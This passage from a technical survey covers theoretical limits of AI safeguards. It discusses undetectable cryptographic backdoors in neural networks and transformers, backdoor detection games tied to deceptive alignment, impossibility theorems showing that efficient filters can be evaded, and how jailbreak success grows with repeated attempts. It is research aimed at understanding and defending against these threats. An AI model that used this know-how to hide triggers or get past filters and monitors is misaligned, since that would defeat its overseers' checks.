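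A guarantee against this kind of attacker has to limit the total leakage over k questions, for every choice of questions and every plausible state of prior knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, then k answers leak at most

k·ε + (a term for dependence between the answers).

The extra term is zero if the answers are independent given the attacker's prior beliefs. Consensus sampling has a similar problem. A tampered model can hide at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a message in one response, which is two bits for R = 3, but a thousand responses could carry 2,000 bits.

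Glukhov and colleagues also construct a mechanism that meets the requirement. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak, capped at 1. The service's usefulness falls to a fraction t of what it was. Suppose the worst answer leaks 1 unit and the provider wants to leak at most 1 unit over 100 questions. Each answer may then leak 0.01 units (ε), so t is 1%, and legitimate users get a blank reply 99 times out of 100 wherever the mechanism applies.

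A better mechanism could do more, but another of their theorems limits how much. A legitimate user can learn at most the sum of three terms from an answer: ε, an amount that depends on how far the user's question differs from the dangerous one, and the amount by which the answer convinces attackers of harmless conclusions. A user whose question is far from anything dangerous may lose nothing. For a virologist who needs nearly the same facts as an attacker, the second term is small, and limiting the leak also limits what the virologist can learn.

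The methods are hard to compare on a single scale, since each has a different sort of cost.

| Method | What it requires | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain certification | A narrow topic, and a guide model trained on it | Score on a medical benchmark falls from 73.4% to 66.7% with a bound of 10^-5 per text, and to 47.7% with 10^-10 |
| Consensus sampling | Several models, enough of them safe and similar | In a test with 30 image prompts, abstained on 37% at R = 1 and on none at R = 4; may abstain almost always on long text |
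| Training-data filtering | Dangerous material that a filter can recognise | No loss found on unrelated benchmarks; the model lacks the removed subject |
| Random blank answers | An estimate of the worst leakage from one answer | Usefulness falls to a fraction t, which was 1% in the example above |

Domain certification would probably sacrifice little for a hospital or a tax office, which wants its chatbot to discuss only its own subject. A general assistant has no such domain, and most of its answers are too long for consensus sampling. Filtering seems to take the least away from the average user, but people who work in the removed field bear almost all of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could use the weakness of filtering to its advantage by giving the model access to a database of the removed material only when it serves trusted users. Virologists would get their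 answers back, and an attacker would have to pose as one of them to get the same access.

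## Models whose harmful inputs are provably hard to find

A model can be computationally safe without being information-theoretically safe, at least for some artificial tasks. Cryptographers have built models with bad inputs that an attacker with unlimited time would find, but finding one efficiently would require breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. The clearest example is the signature-based classifier by Garg and colleagues. It might name the animal in a photograph, and an attacker tries to fool it by changing a few bits.

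### A classifier that checks signatures

Garg and colleagues define security through a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a classifier h on examples it has drawn, then draws one more example x with its true label y and gives x and y to the attacker. The attacker can query h and draw more examples before submitting an input x′. The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and h mislabels it. The classifier may also reject an input as tampered with. A rejection counts as an error if x′ is the same as x, and as a loss for the attacker if x′ differs from x. The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if no efficient attacker can win with probability more than negligibly above R.

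The construction relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a short string, called a signature, for any message, and anyone can use a public verification key to check that the signature belongs to that message. If one-way functions exist, there are signature schemes in which nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages. Garg and colleagues need especially short signatures, so they assume that some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert.

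The construction starts with any classifier whose error rate rises from α on unmodified inputs to a much larger β when an attacker can change b bits. In a simplified version, every input comes with a signature from whoever produced the data, as a photograph would from a camera that signs its images. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise returns the original classifier's label.

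Changing only the signature gains an attacker nothing, because the photograph and its label stay the same. If the attacker changes the photograph, they must forge a new signature to match. Anyone who could efficiently win the game noticeably more often than α could therefore also forge signatures. An attacker with unlimited computation can still win by picking an altered photograph that the old classifier mislabels and trying every possible signature until one passes. Because signatures are short, replacing one takes only a few more bit changes, and the attack works on at least a share β of inputs.

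The simplified version has a flaw that concerns machine learning more than security. The classifier needs the verification key, but a learning algorithm is supposed to receive only examples. If the challenger could give the algorithm extra information, it could just as well provide a finished, robust classifier. Also, nobody without the signing key could produce new examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new pair of keys for every example and attach the verification key to the example.

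The attacker could now replace the attached key with one whose signing key they hold, then sign the altered photograph properly. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the attached key in an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding that can be read correctly even when up to a certain share of its bits are wrong. If the encoded key takes 10,000 bits and the code tolerates 1,000 errors, an attacker limited to 1,000 changes can't make the classifier read a different key. If the old classifier fails after 10 changed bits and a signature is 400 bits long, an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature and needs at most 410 changes.

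Some systems cannot reject an input. A car, for example, has to react to a road sign in some way. For these systems, Garg and colleagues give a second construction, in which efficient attackers have almost no chance of success, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed half the time. With only two labels, the output under such an unlimited attack is no more reliable than a coin toss. But the label in this construction only records whether the input came with a valid signature, so the task is rather contrived. They leave open whether a similar construction exists for natural tasks such as image recognition.

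### Why the gap needs hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose efficient attackers win the game with probability at most α, unbounded attackers win with probability at least β, and β exceeds α by more than a negligible amount. Suppose also that there are efficient ways to draw examples and to check how far apart two inputs are. Then one can efficiently generate problems in NP (problems whose solutions are quick to check) that are hard on average, not just in rare worst cases.

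The proof runs the game until the attacker receives x. It then constructs a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the inputs within b bits of x that h mislabels. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most α. Combining many such formulas widens this gap until nearly every combined formula has a solution but efficient algorithms almost never find one.

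Nobody can prove that such a gap exists without also proving P ≠ NP. Much the same reasoning seems to apply to language models. With greedy decoding, a maximum prompt length and an automated judge, it is quick to check whether a given prompt is a jailbreak. A developer who says that jailbreaks exist but no efficient attacker can find them is therefore claiming that some NP problem is hard on average, usually without being able to say which one. P ≠ NP would not be enough to support this claim, because every problem that training actually produces could still be easy.

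In the converse direction, Garg and colleagues also leave open whether such a gap would yield one-way functions. A one-way function lets someone generate a hard problem together with its solution, but their procedure generates only the problem.

### Secret behaviour inside neural networks

Similar tools can hide bad behaviour in a neural network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any loan application so that the classifier approves it.

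The first construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Reading the code doesn't change this, although a reader might notice a signature check in it. Seeing some of the doctored inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

In the second construction, even people who have all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the backdoored network from an honest one. This guarantee rests on the hardness of lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. However, anyone who sees a single doctored input can then doctor any other, so one leak would act as a universal jailbreak. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out that the result covers only single-layer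 networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which is not true of pre-trained models.

An attacker may not need the key to an undetectable backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the lattice-based construction just described, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. Their construction avoids this for a class of deep networks. In these networks, the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n whole numbers into m values, with m much smaller than n, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.

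The bad inputs in this case are collisions, pairs of different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output, much as a security system might fail to tell two people apart. The trainer holds a secret that gives a collision for any input. Exhaustive search would also find collisions, but if lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm does nearly as well as the trainer, whose advantage grows exponentially with n/m. The trainer could later prove ownership of the network by revealing the secret, which anyone can check with two queries.

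Bogdanov and colleagues add that honestly trained networks of this class also contain such collisions, which are just as hard to find. The hardness comes from an ordinary building block of machine learning, not from a planted key. These networks are probably the closest so far to a natural model with computational but not information-theoretic safety. But a collision is not a dangerous text, and ordinary language models do not have this kind of first layer.

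Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a cryptographic check into the weights of a transformer language model. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient attacker can elicit the hidden behaviour without the key, even with full access to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the construction is not fully undetectable, so an inspector may be able to tell that a hidden behaviour exists without being able to trigger it.

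In these backdoors, the secret enters the model through the weights or the randomness of training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that it cannot enter through labelled training examples alone. If a procedure can train a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, anyone with as many examples can run it and reconstruct the trigger rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn, the procedure can't install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Installation and reconstruction both succeeded with a simple secret rule, and both stayed at chance with a rule based on a lattice problem.

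Refusal training also works through examples, so it is unlikely to produce cryptographic hardness. However, the proof assumes that the person reconstructing the rule has examples of working triggers, and an outsider attacking a chat model may have none.

### From signed inputs to chat requests

All these constructions, apart from the honestly trained networks, need a secret that separates permitted inputs from forbidden ones. A valid signature is hard to produce and easy to check, whereas anyone can write a harmful request and it's often difficult to recognize one. Garg and colleagues protect a signed input against a limited number of changes, but a chat user writes the whole prompt, so an attacker could generate a new pair of keys, sign any input and attach the matching verification key.

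A provider could avoid that last problem by using one fixed key and answering only prompts that carry its own signature, but it would then have to decide which prompts to sign. If it signs only a fixed list, users can ask only the questions on that list. If it signs every prompt that looks harmless, the signer is an input classifier, and attackers will look for harmful prompts that it signs by mistake. The signature stops anyone from bypassing the classifier but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

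A signature can establish who is asking. The database for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues suggested could work this way, with a server that checks each user's credential before giving the model access to the database. *Locket* (2025) develops a scheme for an online chatbot in which only authorised users can use certain features that are dangerous or cost extra. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cyber defence as cases where developers want to restrict some capabilities to authorised users. Such a scheme relies on credentials being computationally hard to forge. That doesn't stop a vetted user from misusing the model or a thief from stealing a credential, and the provider still needs some other way to make the model safe for everyone else.

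With open weights, no server can check anything, so the lock has to be part of the model. Earlier researchers trained models to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. El Feghali and colleagues consider this inherently weak, because modest fine-tuning can restore the capability without the password. The passwords are also less exact than cryptographic keys, which are useless if even one bit is wrong. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that near-miss passwords and some wrong ones reopened such a lock, raising a measure of dangerous behaviour by 0.14 to 0.55 above the base model. A model that learned its password from examples has probably learned an approximate pattern, so the odds of guessing a random 128-bit string are a poor guide to the odds of opening the lock.

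El Feghali and colleagues put the key in the arrangement of the weights instead. Their key is a list of attention heads and neurons to swap, which affects about 5% of the parameters. The model works as an ordinary public model until the swaps turn the same weights into a second model with extra capabilities. In one test, they trained a 180-million-parameter model to memorise 400 invented biographies in its keyed form. The keyed model recalled all 400 and the public one recalled none. They then fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies, and it still recalled none of the other half after 100 passes through the data. Knowing part of the key hardly helped until the known part exceeded 90%.

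This looks much more like a cryptographic key, and the extra compute can be as low as about 5% of pretraining. But El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security, tested only three kinds of attack on small models (up to 650 million parameters), and didn't try a structured search for the right swaps. Their fine-tuning also left traces in the weights that partly reveal which parameters the key moves. A provider can cancel a stolen credential, but nobody can replace the key for weights that people have already downloaded, so a leaked key would unlock every copy permanently.

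### What testers cannot find

Red-teamers search for harmful inputs in much the same way as attackers. If no attacker with a given budget and access can find one, a red team with the same budget and access can't either, so it can't distinguish a model with well-hidden harmful inputs from a model with none.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying robustness. If someone can plant such a backdoor for a training method whose classifiers have no adversarial inputs, then there is also a classifier in which every input has an adversarial version close by, and no efficient test can tell the two kinds of classifier apart. The risk depends on who might hold the backdoor key. A developer who drew the key at random and kept it safe can rely on adversarial inputs being hard to find. The bank in their example can't, and neither can a developer who suspects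 that an employee tampered with the training run.

One defense against a backdoor is to detect the trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this defense as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn input as the trigger, and makes an altered function. The altered function must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender is given either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

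A defender with unlimited computation almost always wins if ε is small enough compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a class of functions is. The defender relearns the function several times from small random samples, then compares the majority answer on the suspicious input with the function's actual answer. The samples seldom include an altered point, so the relearned functions usually give the original answer, which exposes the trigger.

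A defender with limited computation still wins for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But for general programs, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender does barely better than chance, even when shown the trigger. Their proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. This obfuscation exists in theory but is far too slow for practical use.

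Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it recognises that it is in training and badly otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated construction, although a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense. They also note that records of how a model was made could help a defender a great deal. In their construction, for example, a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger.

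A buyer might get some of this help by controlling the training process. In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest seller runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The buyer could supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the seller ran the algorithm with them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a buyer who also depends on the seller to design the training.

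A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 2 + 3 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 61, and has the program compute 2 + 61 = 63, then 3 − 61 = 42, then 63 + 42 = 5. The program never receives the original question, so a wrong answer stored for 2 + 3 does no harm. Any of the three steps may go wrong, but the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions with new random numbers is almost always right.

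Related methods provably neutralise backdoors in models when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions or polynomials. This condition applies to the correct answers, not the model, so a dishonest trainer cannot violate it. Using the idea on a chat model would require replacing a question with other, randomly chosen questions and calculating the right answer from the replies. That works for sums because addition has a simple structure, but there is no obvious way to work out how to treat a burn from the answers to a few random, unrelated questions.

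## Where hardness fails to protect, or protects the attacker

Signed inputs and lattice-based networks are hard to attack because their designers chose a hard problem and drew a random instance of it. Nobody does this for ordinary neural networks, and although there is a hardness theorem about them, they don't get the same protection from it. In some simple settings, an attacker can provably find bad inputs quickly, and in one line of work the defender faces the hard problem instead.

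### Hard in the worst case

In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether such a network has an input with a given property, such as pushing the output past a limit, is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. So if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can find an input with the given property for every ReLU network that has one.

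A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Let the inputs be bits, and take a condition such as "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1". The unit

max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network can have one such unit for each of many conditions and add up the failures. If an input counts as bad when the total is 0, then finding a bad input means satisfying all the conditions at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

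This theorem does not show that any particular network is secure. If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, and a given developer's network need not be one of them. For example, suppose a network has 300 input bits and checks 100 conditions, each on a separate set of three bits. An attacker can find a bad input by satisfying the conditions one at a time, in 100 easy steps. Random guessing would also work, because a random input satisfies each condition with probability 7/8 and all of them with probability (7/8)^100, so finding a bad input takes about 630,000 tries on average.

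Cryptography requires average-case hardness, meaning that an instance drawn the way the system actually draws it must be hard with overwhelming probability. A training method that produced hard-to-attack networks 99% of the time would not meet this standard, because the attacker would still win in the remaining 1% of cases, which is far from negligible. Nobody has proved even this weaker guarantee for the language models people use.

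If anything, NP-completeness works against defenders. A developer who wants to certify a network has to show that no input jailbreaks it, while an attacker needs only one input that does, and can switch to another network if the first is too difficult.

### Small changes that an efficient search can find

Some theorems even prove that the search is easy for an attacker who starts from a random input and wants to cause an error by changing as little of it as possible.

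Such small changes exist for a general reason. Toss 10,000 fair coins, and suppose a classifier errs whenever at least 5,117 of them land heads, which happens about 1% of the time. The number of heads rarely strays far from 5,000, so for 99% of sequences an attacker can cause an error by turning over 234 coins or fewer. Much the same is true of any other set of errors with a probability of 1%, however irregular, as long as the coordinates are independent. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If errors have probability ε, then all but a share δ of inputs are within roughly

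√(n · ln(1/(εδ)))

changes of an error, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of coordinates.

A small change can exist and still be hard to find, since there are astronomically many ways to pick 234 coins out of 10,000. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved that defenders cannot rely on this difficulty in this setting. Their attacker queries the classifier, looks up correct answers and draws further random inputs, but never looks inside the classifier. If the classifier has a constant error rate, the attacker can turn almost any input into an error in polynomial time with on the order of √n changes.

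In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) improved the attack to match the existence bound up to a constant. Their attack works for any non-negligible error rate, whereas the earlier one needed a rate well above 1/√n (1% when there are 10,000 coordinates). The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order, estimates how much changing each one would raise the chance of an error, and changes only those with a large effect. Etesami and colleagues also prove that simpler attackers, which fix all their queries in advance or query only inputs near the starting point, may need exponentially many queries.

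### One step on a random network

For some networks, an attacker with the weights hardly has to search at all. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied functions of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x).

The input x is a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, and the label is the sign of f(x). The network has k units with random weights wᵢ, random signs aᵢ and a fixed nonlinear function ψ, such as ReLU.

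With high probability, f(x) and its slope in the steepest direction are both around 1 in size, and the slope barely changes until x has moved a distance comparable to √d. Near x, f is therefore almost linear, and one step of roughly constant length down (or up) the slope changes the sign of f. With d = 10,000, the input has length 100, so the step is on the order of 1% of that length. The attacker has to compute one gradient, which takes about as much work as running the network a few times.

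The proof requires the number of units to grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU, it also requires somewhat more units than input dimensions. With ReLU, one fixed direction works for nearly every input, so an attacker who knows it could reuse it much like a universal jailbreak. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to fully connected networks with several layers. It also points out that concentration of measure explains why adversarial inputs are common but not why such a simple method finds them.

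Bubeck and colleagues note that training networks on adversarial inputs can make them partly resistant to one-step attacks. In earlier experiments, attacks with several steps still worked on such networks, and training on those stronger attacks gave better protection. This does not yet have a full theoretical explanation.

### How far these theorems reach

A language model breaks most of these assumptions. Its weights come from training. Its prompts are made of separate tokens, so a gradient step usually ends at a point that matches no prompt. Eliciting a long, accurate recipe is also a more demanding goal than changing the sign of one number. The words of a prompt are not independent either, which matters because, as Garg and colleagues point out, the attack on inputs with independent coordinates left open whether other distributions can be attacked. Their signed inputs can be hard to attack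 because each signature depends on the rest of the input.

Attacking a chat model is easier in one respect, because the attacker can write any prompt and has no reason to stay close to a given one. The theorems about small changes are then hardly needed, since the attacker can keep drawing random inputs until one causes an error, whether or not the parts of each input are independent.

Etesami and colleagues also cover sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones, as in text from a language model. The attacker sees each item as it is generated and may override some of them, and later items then depend on the changed sequence. The number of overrides needed follows the same formula. Suppose an answer is harmful with probability 10^-4 and the attacker wants to raise this to 99%. Ignoring the constant factor, this takes about 370 overrides in a 10,000-token answer and about 37 in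 a 100-token answer, which is more than a third of the shorter answer. Ordinary users of a chat service don't have this kind of control over the output.

The independence assumption is more realistic for training data. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that if a chosen bad outcome already has a constant probability, an attacker can make it nearly certain by replacing about √m of m independent training examples with other correctly labelled ones. For a million examples, the attacker would replace on the order of 1,000. The attack runs in polynomial time, but it evaluates the learning algorithm repeatedly, and for a large language model each evaluation would be a full training run.

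These theorems show that a network's size and complexity alone are no reason to expect jailbreaks to be hard to find, though they do not prove that finding them in language models is easy.

### When the filter faces the hard problem

An input filter must decide whether a prompt will lead to a harmful answer, which can also be computationally hard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can do this.

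Their theorem starts with a generator G of ordinary prompts that are varied enough to be hard to predict. The filter has to let these prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything. For any such G there exist a model M′ and a second generator G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts make M′ produce harmful output. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G. M′ behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all prompts from G, so tests with such prompts would be very unlikely to reveal the problem.

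A filter distinguishes G from G′ to the extent that it accepts prompts from one more often than prompts from the other. Cryptographers call the difference between the two acceptance rates the filter's advantage, and the theorem limits it. If the advantage is at most 0.1 percentage points and the filter accepts 99% of ordinary prompts, it accepts at least 98.9% of the harmful ones. A filter that blocked half of the harmful prompts would have to block almost half of the ordinary ones too.

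A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its creator can produce quickly but that takes everyone else a set amount of time to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard example in 1996. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, after each squaring keeping only the remainder from division by n, the product of two secret primes p and q. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The squarings raise r to the power 2^t, and someone who knows p and q can first replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The answer is therefore 2^4 = 16, the same result as ten squarings would give.

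Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists. A quantum computer could find the primes by factoring n. Newer puzzles use lattice problems that may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with every kind of time-lock puzzle.

The theorem applies only if the filter is much faster than the model. In the formal version, the model takes about t steps per token, and the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t were 10^12, it would cover only filters that take well under a million steps. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap is realistic, noting that Llama Guard 4, a widely available filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chat models. But the ratio of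 model sizes is a poor guide to whether the theorem applies, because time-lock puzzles depend on how many steps each system can perform in sequence.

The limit on the advantage is also looser than usual in cryptography. It shrinks as the security parameter grows, but too slowly to count as negligible. If the advantage were 1%, a provider might notice a difference after comparing around 10,000 prompts from one account with normal traffic. The theorem thus doesn't rule out detecting attackers by monitoring accounts, although an attacker who already has a working technique would hardly need that many prompts.

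Other versions of the theorem cover stronger filters, at the price of stronger assumptions about the model.

| Filter checks | Attacker and model share | Unproved assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nothing | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | A secret key | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | The model's public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption is secure | All efficient filters |
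| Answers | Nothing | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model |

### Answers that no filter can judge

An output filter has access to the answer as well as the prompt, which should make harm easier to detect. For output filters, Ball and colleagues define harm with a harmfulness oracle H, a function that scores harmless answers 0 and more harmful answers higher. H represents what would really happen if someone acted on the answer. Neither the model nor the filter can consult H while the service is running, though both may have learned from examples of its scores.

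They prove that for every sufficiently varied model M, there are a model M′ of similar speed and an oracle H′ such that M′ can give answers that H′ scores as harmful but that no efficient filter can tell apart from M's normal answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The theorem is meant for harms that are difficult to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters would be trivial to build if harmful answers were easy to recognise. Their example of a harm that is difficult to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customers. The theorem is much less relevant to a bomb recipe that any chemist would recognise.

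Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the proof changes the definition of harm along with the model. As they describe it, M′ and H′ share a covert channel that the filter cannot detect, and H′ classifies an answer as harmful because of the hidden message, no matter how innocent the prompt was. This conflicts with their completeness requirement, that a system behave as intended when nobody is attacking it.

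The objection seems right for jailbreaks. A provider usually has a fixed definition of what it wants to block, such as working instructions for a weapon, and the theorem does not show that a filter for that definition must fail. Ball and colleagues could reply that the person who receives an answer may have more time than the filter had. A filter might get a second per answer, while an attacker can spend a month working out what the answer means. In the conference version of their paper, they conclude that output filters can fail if they are computationally weaker than the people who use the output.

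### Are the constructed models a fair test?

M′ has a harmful mode that its designer built for the proof, and no company would knowingly build such a model. Kaneko proved that labelled examples alone cannot install a secret rule that is too hard to learn, so ordinary training is also unlikely to produce the versions with keys. This argument does not apply to the version without a key, because a filter given enough time could recognise its prompts.

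Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work whatever happens inside the model, so a single counterexample is enough. They note that a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts seemed equally artificial until attackers used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reply for a regulator, or for a customer who doesn't trust the company selling the model. It is less convincing for a developer filtering its own model, who would first want evidence that the model behaves like the counterexample.

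Their experiments provide only a little of that evidence. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% passed one open filter and 79% passed another, and disguising the prompts usually raised these rates. But both filters were small, and weak filters fail for many reasons unrelated to cryptography. A better filter of the same size might have caught many of the same prompts.

A provider can also avoid the main theorem by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues respond in the preprint that the provider could then use the filter in place of the model, and would still need a way to align the filter. They make the same point about a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard a more powerful agent with a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. Still, a company might sensibly pay for two models if judging answers is a narrower job, for which it can train and test a model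 separately.

Villa and colleagues prove that this division of labour works in principle. If one model reliably meets one requirement and a second reliably judges whether answers meet another, the combined system meets both. They expect the judge to be about as complex as the model it checks, and cite Ball and colleagues to suggest that this may be unavoidable. However, most of the problem is building a reliable judge, which their theorem assumes already exists.

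Ball and colleagues' result also doesn't cover a filter that reads the model's internals, because such a filter can use computation the model has already done. They conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights, and that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. The second conclusion goes beyond what they prove. They show that much weaker filters fail for some models, but not that equal resources are necessary for every model or sufficient for any. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) also overstates the result by applying it to every filter-based system.

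Filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on are harder to rule out. The theorem about them depends on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in text that survive some kinds of editing. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, some model has harmful prompts that survive those edits too. But Ball and colleagues say that no known watermark survives all edits, so the theorem may not cover a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly. Such rewriting would also risk changing what honest users meant to ask.

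In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested the limits of filters by putting several kinds around open and commercial models and varying how many queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful answers fell as the filters made more queries, but it levelled off above zero for every model and filter. This is weak evidence for a permanent floor, because they used keywords to identify harmful answers, and keywords also flag harmless answers about security. Even a perfect filter could therefore appear to level off above zero.

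## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

The number of tries an attacker makes matters at least as much as the number of queries a filter makes. In cryptography, the chance of success has to stay negligible for any number of tries an attacker could feasibly make. A million random guesses at a 128-bit key succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10^-33, and a trillion with about 3 × 10^-27. Attacks on language models start from a far higher success rate, and researchers have measured how that rate grows over thousands of tries. Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve once most requests have succeeded, which affects predictions of how long the remaining refusals will last.

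### Two basic curves

If an attacker makes independent tries at one request, each with the same chance p of success, the probability that all N tries fail is

(1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Random guesses at a 128-bit key follow the same formula with p = 2^-128, so the key is secure only because p is so small.

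The attack success rate is an average over many requests, and some requests are harder than others. Write θ for a request's chance of success on one try. As a simple case, let θ be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^N dθ = 1/(N + 1).

Suppose θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. For each request, the chance that all N attempts fail still falls exponentially with N, but the average over requests falls only in proportion to 1/N. This is because the requests for which all N attempts fail are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and about 1/N of all requests are in that range.

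The beta distribution covers many more cases. It has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1), so the even spread is the case a = b = 1. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the average failure rate for any a and b:

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ C · N^(−a).

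Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. The first fraction, C, does not depend on N, and the second approaches N^(−a) as N grows, which is a power law. A small exponent a means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so failures fall slowly. With a = 0.3, each tenfold increase in tries about halves the remaining failures, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5.

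Both columns below start from an average success rate of 1% per try.

| Tries | Success if every request has θ = 1% | Success if θ follows a beta distribution with a = 0.3 and b = 29.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 66% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 96% |

The second curve is slower because the easy requests succeed early, so the remaining ones are harder. Each failure is evidence that a request is hard. After N failures on the same request, the chance that the next try succeeds is a/(a + b + N), which in this example drops from 1% to 0.23% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 1,000. By contrast, a million wrong guesses at a 128-bit key barely change the chance that the next guess is right.

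The slower curve protects only against an attacker who needs the answer to one particular request. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can pick a new request at random for each try. Each try then has the average 1% chance of success, as Feng and colleagues point out, so the probability of at least one success follows the faster curve.

### The exponents that researchers have measured

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues attacked models by repeated sampling and found that, for most of them, failures across a set of requests fell roughly as a power of the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, since independent tries at a single request should give an exponential curve. They reanalysed the data, which covered Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set of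 harmful requests. The failure rate for each request did fall exponentially, and the power law appeared only when they averaged across requests.

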